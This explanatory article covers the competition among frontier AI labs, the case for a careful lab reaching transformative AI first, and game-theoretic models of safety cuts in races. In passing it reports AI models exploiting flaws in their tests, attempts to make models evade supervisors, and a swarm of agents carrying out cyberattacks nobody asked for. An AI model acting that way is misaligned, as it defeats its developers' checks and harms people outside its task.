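# The race between frontier AI labs and the argument that a mission-driven lab must reach transformative AI first

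## The companies, the technology and what is meant by a race

The race between frontier AI labs is the competition among a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The founders of several of these companies started them for an unusual reason. They believed that AI could do enormous harm and that somebody would build it regardless, so careful people ought to be at the front. Critics doubt that a careful company stays different from its rivals for long once it competes with them, and some think its arrival only makes all the companies hurry.

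The question is pressing now because AI systems do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

### What the labs are building

Frontier models are neural networks, mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable settings. Developers first train a model to predict text, program code and other data, using data centers full of specialized chips, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The industry calls the chips and their running time "compute". Frontier models need so much of it that only companies with access to billions of dollars can build them.

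Labs and their critics use several terms for the more advanced AI that might follow. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI. OpenAI's mission refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best human experts at nearly everything.

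Transformative AI describes an effect on the world, while AGI and superintelligence describe how a machine compares with people, so a system could be transformative without being AGI, or the reverse. A system that could only do laboratory research would fall well short of AGI, yet it might transform medicine and industry within a few years. An AGI that cost more to run than the workers it could replace might change very little for a while.

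Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. By this definition, it has already begun. Some writers use the phrase more narrowly. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, defines it as the stage at which AI has become so good at training itself that its abilities grow explosively. Nobody knows whether the gradual process leads to the explosive stage, and much of the case for being first depends on the answer.

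According to the same report, Anthropic told investors in early November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, that it was using AI to speed up its own research, that it had once failed to notice a large acceleration in time, and that it might soon cross the threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy. A week later, an amended filing said the company had met that threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that any existing model had crossed the threshold. Skeptics point out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a lab close to self-improving AI is attractive to investors. But misleading investors is illegal, so the warning deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

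### The safety work that costs time

Alignment is one kind of safety work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever scores well. A model graded on whether its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to exploit flaws in the tests. To find out which, researchers put the model into situations unlike its training and study its internal workings. They then change the training data and try again. Each round uses staff and compute that could have gone into a more capable model.

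The other kind is testing and safeguarding a model before people use it. Testers try to get it to help with a biological weapon, break into a computer network or evade the people supervising it. Where they succeed, engineers add filters that block dangerous requests, restrict who can use the model, or set up monitoring. They also have to protect the model's files from theft. Much of this work happens at the end, when the product is nearly finished and a competitor may be about to release its own. The company can easily estimate the sales it would lose by testing for another week.

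Both of these jobs are necessary, however well either one is done. A perfectly obedient model will obey someone planning a poisoning who lies convincingly, and filters on users' requests do little to stop a model from pursuing its own aims.

Both jobs get harder as progress speeds up. According to IT之家, Anthropic told investors of a risk that its models' abilities could improve faster than the company could develop, check and install safety measures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

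### Who is competing

The main competitors as of December 2026 are these.

| Developer | Founded | Legal form | Stated aim | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Sales of ChatGPT and other products; Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, listed on the stock market | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Sales of its Claude models; public shareholders; technology companies |
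| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent | Building AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising |
| Meta | 2004 | Listed company | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Understanding the universe | SpaceX and its shareholders |
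| DeepSeek (China) | 2023 | Private company | AGI | Started with money from a hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Alibaba (China) | 1999 | Listed company | AGI, then superintelligence | Online retail and cloud computing |

Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu also build large models in China.

A mission-driven lab is a developer whose founding documents put a public aim, such as safe AI, above profit. OpenAI began as a clear case, a nonprofit. It added a for-profit arm in 2019, and in October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, as controlling the business and keeping the mission at the center. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but in April 2026 all but one of the foundation's own directors also sat on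 the company's board, so the foundation's board was largely overseeing its own members.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, fits the definition less neatly. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, its directors must balance its public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects, a weaker duty than putting the mission first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Willison (2026) compared the company's incorporation papers and found that its stated purpose had changed slightly, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions. Most people in this debate count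 Anthropic as mission-driven anyway, because its founders gave safety as the reason for the company.

DeepMind's founders had high ambitions for AI too, and spent years seeking more independence from Google, which bought the company in 2014. They failed in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to speed up its work after OpenAI's ChatGPT became hugely popular.

Money explains much of this history. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind, which Google already owned, had total spending of $442 million. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion at the start but had given only $133 million by 2021. A for-profit arm could raise money from investors and offer shares to staff, as rival companies did.

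The sums are now much larger. In November 2026 Anthropic completed a public share sale of about $93.5 billion and sold another $26 billion of stock to a group of technology companies that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI has put off its own public offering until 2027. To fund itself until then, it is raising up to $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue (Dina, 2026). It had reportedly received $11 billion by November (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceX went public in June (Parekh, 2026).

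Most of this money is for compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, several times all the money it has ever raised. The rivals also have financial ties to one another. Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it, and Microsoft has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The shares that Google and Microsoft bought in November carry almost no voting rights, but Google's would partly offset its losses if Anthropic succeeded.

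### What turns competition into a race

Competition between companies becomes a dangerous race when being early brings a large reward and the harm from haste falls on everyone. Most business rivalry does not meet these conditions. A bakery that opens a month after its neighbor can still sell bread, and if it hurries and burns the loaves, it bears the loss itself.

Each condition is familiar on its own. Two drug companies chasing the same patent stand to gain a lot by being early, but if one wastes money in the rush, its investors bear the loss. A factory that pollutes a river harms people who never bought its products, but it gains no advantage by polluting before the factory next door. When both conditions hold, each company has a reason to hurry that grows stronger as its rivals speed up, and most of the danger falls on people who have no say.

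To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that skipping a test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most the value of their shares, so their part of the expected cost is no more than $1.5 billion. If skipping the test brings in $2 billion of extra profit, the owners have an expected gain of at least $500 million, while the world has an expected net loss of $8 billion. Human extinction would kill the owners too, but an owner who thinks only of himself would still leave the other eight billion deaths out of the calculation.

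It is uncertain how much a company gains by being early. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, ahead of its main competitors, and in September 2026 it was still the fifth-most-visited website in the world. But Anthropic started more than five years after OpenAI, and investors now value it more highly, so latecomers can catch up commercially. The bigger claim is that this will change once AI does most AI research, because the leading company could use its better models to extend its lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on that claim. On his reading, the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

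The term "race dynamics" refers to how each developer's speed and caution respond to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. Mistaken beliefs about the size of the prize or a rival's progress can produce the same behavior as correct ones. For example, a lab that wrongly thinks a competitor is three months from a breakthrough may cut its testing short.

### Companies and states

People also speak of an AI race between the United States and China, which is a different contest. Companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, while governments want economic and military strength and have tools no company has, such as export bans, subsidies and defense budgets. China has set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

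The two contests overlap. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded military AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's trust, has called AI "a defining factor in geopolitical competition". In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting its models' answers on a huge scale to copy their abilities. It warned that foreign labs could pass such abilities to their countries' armed forces and intelligence services. The warning may be true, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it.

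It still helps to distinguish the race between American labs from the race between the United States and China, because the remedies differ. Congress could pass a law that slowed every American lab at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. No authority can bind both the United States and China in this way, so restraint between them would need an agreement and some means of checking it. The common excuse that an American company can't slow down because of China also leaves out the American rivals that would carry on without it. If Anthropic stopped work tomorrow, OpenAI or Google would probably be best placed to take its customers.

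### Counterfactual impact

To judge whether a careful lab does any good, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The difference is the lab's counterfactual impact. Suppose a man collapses on a busy street and a passerby calls an ambulance. If three other people already had their phones out, her call saved a few seconds at most. On an empty road at night, the same call might have saved his life.

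A lab's good works also need to be compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose it invents a better way to test models for dangerous abilities. If a rival would have published the same method two months later, the lab's contribution is two months of better testing. The contribution is much larger if nobody else would have developed the method for years. The lab's harms count in the same way, including any extent to which it speeds up the industry. A well-meaning lab that does good safety research could therefore still leave the world worse off than if it had never existed.

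Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without Anthropic or OpenAI, so estimates of their impact rest on indirect evidence, such as who did something first, how soon others followed, and whether those others were already working on it.

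## The case for getting there first, premise by premise

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI announced its founding that December.

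Altman's few lines contain most of the first-arrival argument, the claim that a careful developer should try to build transformative AI before less careful ones do. The public can read them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the company's nonprofit structure. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), did not decide whether his complaint was justified. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but they are only a selection. OpenAI published some of them during the dispute, and parts of others are redacted.

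People at OpenAI and Anthropic have since made three versions of the argument, which differ in what the careful lab has to achieve. In the first, it has to win the race. In the second, it only has to be among the leaders, where it can study the strongest models and get governments to listen. In the third, it only has to set an example that its rivals follow.

### Winning

In June 2015 Altman described the new lab's mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

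In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a description he offered no evidence for.

The danger in these emails is mostly that one company or person ends up with too much power, so a "careful" lab had to share power as well as avoid accidents. This caused trouble in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Any lab that sets out to win has this problem, because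 winning would give it the power it wanted to keep from others.

Winning is also expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He wanted it to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. Single companies have now committed to spend many times that on compute. By January 2018 Musk had decided that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left its board the next month.

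Not all of his colleagues thought OpenAI had to win. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman replied to him, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged that OpenAI keep to its founding documents, quotes Brockman as saying elsewhere that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI likewise said in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, and it promised to stop competing with a careful project that got close first.

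### Being at the frontier

OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). The charter claims that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This claim does not depend on OpenAI winning the race. The charter does not explain why advocacy alone would be insufficient.

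Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers with only weaker models would be unable to study them. For example, they can't test a method for catching deception on a model too simple to deceive. Some safety techniques also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how well each technique works as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on those models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

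Anthropic argued that safety researchers need their own organization to build the model they study, because a paying customer's access to another company's model is too limited for studying its internal workings or changing how it is trained. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

The case for owning a model is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Outsiders with that access could do some of this work without owning a frontier lab. But companies must be willing to grant it, and a company with a poor safety record has good reason to refuse.

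Anthropic also admitted that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working with systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude to the public only after the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. For a time, the company could study a strong model while putting little pressure on its competitors, which a lab that needs sales to pay for its next model can't easily do.

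The other reason for being at the frontier is to be listened to. In 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to give governments trusted and unbiased advice, because he had often heard that they mistrusted companies' recommendations. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". A lab with a dangerous model can show it to officials, while an outside critic can only predict that somebody will build one. But officials may reasonably wonder whether a company that sells AI is exaggerating its product's power or asking for rules that suit it.

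The shortest statement of this version is in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It describes Anthropic's decision to build a technology the company considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Altman has moved away from the charter's wording. His *Our principles* (2026) gives no version of the claim about the cutting edge and states that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone."

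### Setting an example

In the same 2018 email to Musk, Brockman also said he wanted OpenAI to keep other developers honest and open by "leading by example". A version of this idea has since become Anthropic's central strategy. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes competitors to match it.

In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by a race to the top he means that Anthropic should demonstrate that a lab can work responsibly and rely on market-like forces, such as competition for staff, to spread its practices. He does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. On this account, Anthropic could do a lot of good without being first. Amodei still wants democracies to build powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

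He also concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can pull the others up with more force, but it also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works for a company in second or third place, only less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against Amodei. He writes that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. If a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to try to be first. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, which would make them a weak justification for so much extra speed. A reader who thinks better of those standards will find the tradeoff more attractive, but still has to consider the downsides of the extra speed.

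OpenAI illustrated the problem, apparently unintentionally, in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, where it wrote that its impact includes how it influences others. As evidence, it cited both new safety work at other organizations and the vibrant competition from products similar to ChatGPT. A successful lab's rivals will certainly try to copy whatever makes it money, and they may also copy its safety tests.

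### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for founding a careful lab has six premises.

1. Somebody will build transformative AI whether or not the careful lab exists.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. The careful lab would build it more safely than its rivals would.
4. The careful lab has a real chance of being first.
5. Its entry does not add more risk than it removes.
6. It stays careful until the technology arrives.

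The argument needs all six premises if the lab has to win. It doesn't need the premise that the lab has a real chance of being first if the lab hopes to set an example, because the lab may do most of its good by changing what the winner does.

No single premise settles the matter, though people often argue as if it were enough to show that the lab's staff are sincere or that the technology is unstoppable. A sincere lab can still do harm if its arrival makes everyone hurry, and a small chance of winning is worth little if the lab would behave much like its rivals. Putting the premises into one inequality shows how they trade off against one another.

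### The entry condition

Let R be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds transformative AI first, and C the chance if the careful lab does. A catastrophe is any outcome as bad as the ones the founders feared, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Let p be the careful lab's chance of being first. The lab's entry may add some risk whoever wins, for instance by making all the developers hurry, and A is that added risk. The lab may also make its rivals safer through its research or example, and I is the amount by which this cuts the risk when a rival comes first.

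Without the careful lab, a rival is bound to be first, and the risk is simply R. With the lab in the race, there are two possibilities. It comes first with probability p, and the risk is then C + A. Otherwise a rival comes first, and the risk is R − I + A. The total risk with entry is therefore

p(C + A) + (1 − p)(R − I + A).

The added risk applies in both cases, so it contributes exactly A to the total. Subtracting the total from R gives the reduction in risk that the lab brings about, which is p(R − C) + (1 − p)I − A. Entry helps only if this is greater than zero, or in other words if

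p(R − C) + (1 − p)I > A.

This is the entry condition. The left side is the good the lab does, partly by winning and partly by influencing a rival that wins. The right side is the harm it does by taking part.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 20% if a rival is first and 15% if the careful lab is. The lab has a one-in-three chance of being first and no influence on its rivals. The left side is then a third of 5 percentage points, or 1.67 points. If the lab's entry adds more risk than that, the world would be safer without the lab. Now suppose the lab also cuts its rivals' risk by 1 point. Rivals are first two times out of three, so this adds 0.67 points to the left side, and the lab can add up to 2.33 points of risk without doing net harm.

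Even if a lab is a quarter safer than its rivals, the benefit of its joining the race exceeds the added risk by only a small margin. The lab prevents a catastrophe only when it wins and a rival would have caused one, but it adds risk in every case.

Each premise corresponds to part of the condition. If somebody will build the technology anyway, the risk without the lab is R rather than something lower. R and C differ only if it matters who is first, and C is lower than R only if the lab is more careful than its rivals. C depends on how careful the lab is when it builds the technology, perhaps many years after its founding. Suppose there is an even chance that competition will by then have reduced its caution to its rivals' level. C then averages 17.5%, and a lab without influence can add only 0.83 points of risk before the condition fails. The lab's chance of being first is p, and the premise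 that entry removes more risk than it adds is the whole inequality.

OpenAI's founders argued about these same quantities, and Musk's main concern in 2018 was p. In the released emails, he gave OpenAI a small but nonzero chance of becoming even a counterweight to Google. Less than five years later, ChatGPT had Google hurrying to catch up, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judges that Anthropic is now winning the race. So people close to the industry have been badly wrong about p, and a lab's current position is weak evidence of where it will finish.

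OpenAI also heard warnings about A early on. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI research away "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, described a situation in which a lab has a low p and still adds to A. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale.

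The condition also quantifies the tension that Amodei describes. Suppose the lab with a one-in-three chance of winning and 1 point of influence could raise its chance to one in two by spending more and moving faster. The left side would rise from 2.33 points to 3, so the push would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.67 points of risk for everyone. If leading also doubled the lab's influence, as Amodei's argument suggests it might, the limit would be 1.17 points. A lab that already has a lot of influence gains less from winning, because its rivals would be nearly as safe as it is.

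The case for entry also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's 2023 statement described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are already close to good enough, so R and C are both near zero and it hardly matters who wins. Anthropic said the stakes of its work would then be much lower. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make advanced AI safe, so R and C are both very high and careful engineering barely separates them. A lab could then help only by persuading others to stop. The case for entry is strongest in the intermediate scenarios, where safety is difficult but achievable with enough work. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe we are in an intermediate scenario, because the strategy would not be justified otherwise. Amodei may be right, but he has spent years building a company on that assumption, so his confidence is weak independent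 evidence for it.

Nobody can measure any of these quantities precisely. The condition also treats "first" as a single moment and leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei considers enormous. Leaving out the benefits matters less than it seems to, because if somebody will build the technology anyway, most of its benefits will arrive too.

### Is the technology coming anyway?

Altman gave no reason in 2015 for thinking that nobody could stop AI, but Amodei gave several in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. He also argued that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

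A lab deciding whether to enter the race needs only the claim about one company, which is much easier to defend than the others. Karpathy wrote in 2018 that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. If so, no lab has a secret that the others need. Big companies were also spending heavily before OpenAI had achieved anything. Facebook verbally offered one of OpenAI's early researchers about $1.25 million a year, according to the emails, and Google was already far ahead of everyone in published research.

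It is less clear that others would have been nearly as fast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that when he worked at OpenAI, many people inside and outside the company did not accept the scaling hypothesis, the simple idea that models keep getting better as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Several of Anthropic's future founders helped settle the question. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with size, and they then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model. Without their work, the technology would probably still have come, but perhaps some years later.

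A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a copy of the emails on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that DeepMind had no real competition in the race for AGI until Musk, afraid of what Google would do with it, backed OpenAI and dramatically intensified the race. This is one reader's opinion, and it overlooks how hard Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers. But it suggests how the premise could become true because labs believe it. When depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In the same way, if five labs each keep going because they expect the other four to, each of them is right about the others. No single lab could then stop the technology, even though all five together could.

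Karpf rejects inevitability altogether, arguing that new technologies develop toward whatever makes money and that regulation changes what makes money. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that laws can't affect AI. It is a weaker objection to a lab's decision to enter the race, because a company can't pass laws and has to decide what to do under existing rules.

Amodei's position has shifted. In January 2026 he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable, though he allowed for slight moderation. In September he wrote that "We must slow the pace", and asked for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. These reasons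 make slowing down more urgent but no easier. Altman and Musk nevertheless responded favorably within days, so slowing down may never have been as hopeless as it looked while each company was waiting for the others. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

The entry condition is very sensitive to this premise. The lab with a one-in-three chance of winning and no influence lowers the risk from 20% to 18.3%, before counting any risk it adds. But if there was a 10% chance that nobody would have built transformative AI without the lab, and its entry makes the technology certain, the risk without it is only 18%, so the lab does harm even if A is zero. With these numbers, the case for entry fails if that chance is above one in twelve.

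A single lab is more likely to speed up the technology than to determine whether it is ever built, so the harm it does depends on how people would have used the extra time. Amodei thinks they would have wasted it in 2023, when some people were calling for a pause, because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But speeding up the industry by a year in 2020 also brings the dangerous period forward by up to a year, which leaves governments less time to prepare for it.

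A lab founded today has more reason than Altman had in 2015 to assume that someone else will build transformative AI if it doesn't. At least seven companies are building frontier models or trying to, and the rest would continue if one closed. Two of the strongest are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders started them because they made the same assumption.

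## Why developers in a race spend less on safety

Each lab chooses how careful to be while watching the others, so R and C in the entry condition, which describe a rival and a careful lab, are not fixed. A lab that is two weeks ahead may lose first place if it spends an extra month on testing, however much its staff care about safety, while a lab that is two years ahead can spend that month and stay first. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that even if every company would prefer to release safe systems, many believe they can't, because a competitor might beat them to market.

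A race to the bottom occurs when each developer cuts safety because the others do. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this process. Nobody can use them to calculate the real chance of a disaster, but they help show what makes the pressure to cut safety stronger or weaker.

### A leader and a follower

An early and influential model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. More safety therefore always slows a team down, but a more capable team can take more precautions than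 a less capable one and still go as fast.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the first AI affects the outcome, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. Teams still gamble on safety, even though none can shift the harm from its own recklessness onto the others.

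To see why, suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and does so safely with probability s. Staying behind is therefore worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The leader can raise its safety until the follower is indifferent between the two:

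s − D = (1 − e)s.

Rearranging gives es = D, so

s = D/e,

or complete safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the leader took fewer precautions, it would still win but would be more likely to cause a disaster. If it took more, the follower would overtake it with even fewer.

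Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, so the follower can catch up only by being 30 percentage points less safe. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower could overtake with a 30% chance of success, or let the leader win with a 60% chance of success. It values the leader's success half as much as its own, so both options are worth 0.3 to it. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The follower now takes no precautions, so the leader would lose its advantage if its safety were any higher than 0.3.

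Halving the lead has the same effect as doubling the enmity. With a lead of 0.15 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is again 70%.

The follower never wins in any of these examples, but the leader would be completely safe if the follower weren't there. The leader's caution also depends much more on its position than on its character, since both teams have the same values and either would choose complete safety if it were alone. This is a problem for the premise that a careful lab would build transformative AI more safely than its rivals. A lab that has been careful while comfortably ahead, or while too far behind to matter, may be much less careful with a competitor right behind it.

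### Minding who wins

In the formula, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity but not on the leader's own. So a second-place lab that dreads the leader's victory makes the leader less safe, even if its reasons are principled.

In the founders' emails, Musk described a victory for DeepMind as really bad news, which suggests an enmity not far below 1. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, which suggests a lower enmity, since he considered a disaster clearly worse than losing. The first-arrival argument depends on the premise that it matters who builds the technology first, and the more strongly the labs believe this, the more danger they will accept to avoid losing.

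In the model, enmity means only the dislike of a rival's safe success. A founder who fears a rival's victory because he expects the rival to be reckless isn't showing enmity, because the rival's safety level already reflects that recklessness. But people who fear a rival rarely separate fear of its recklessness from dislike of its safe success. Musk, for example, complained that DeepMind would rule the world, which a company might do even with a perfectly obedient AI.

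Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Financial ties such as Google's stake in Anthropic may also reduce it, though Google's managers might still hate to come second.

### More teams and more information

The full version of the model allows any number of teams, and each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. This maximum determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If μ is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race, and every team drops its precautions completely.

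Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. When no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. When all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses D/e, as before. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

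| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the average lead shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Weaker enmity never raises the risk and usually lowers it a lot.

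Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know where they stand. If neither of the two teams knows this and enmity is 1, a team that cuts its safety from 100% to 90% raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added a 10% chance of disaster without gaining anything. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut. When both teams know where they stand, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how much safety it needs to cut to stay ahead.

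There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this situation and the winner out of five is unlikely to be weak. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than leaving each team knowing only its own.

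Frontier labs know a good deal about one another because they sell their models and publish test scores, but less about what their rivals haven't yet released. This doesn't mean they should hide more, because secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues note. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

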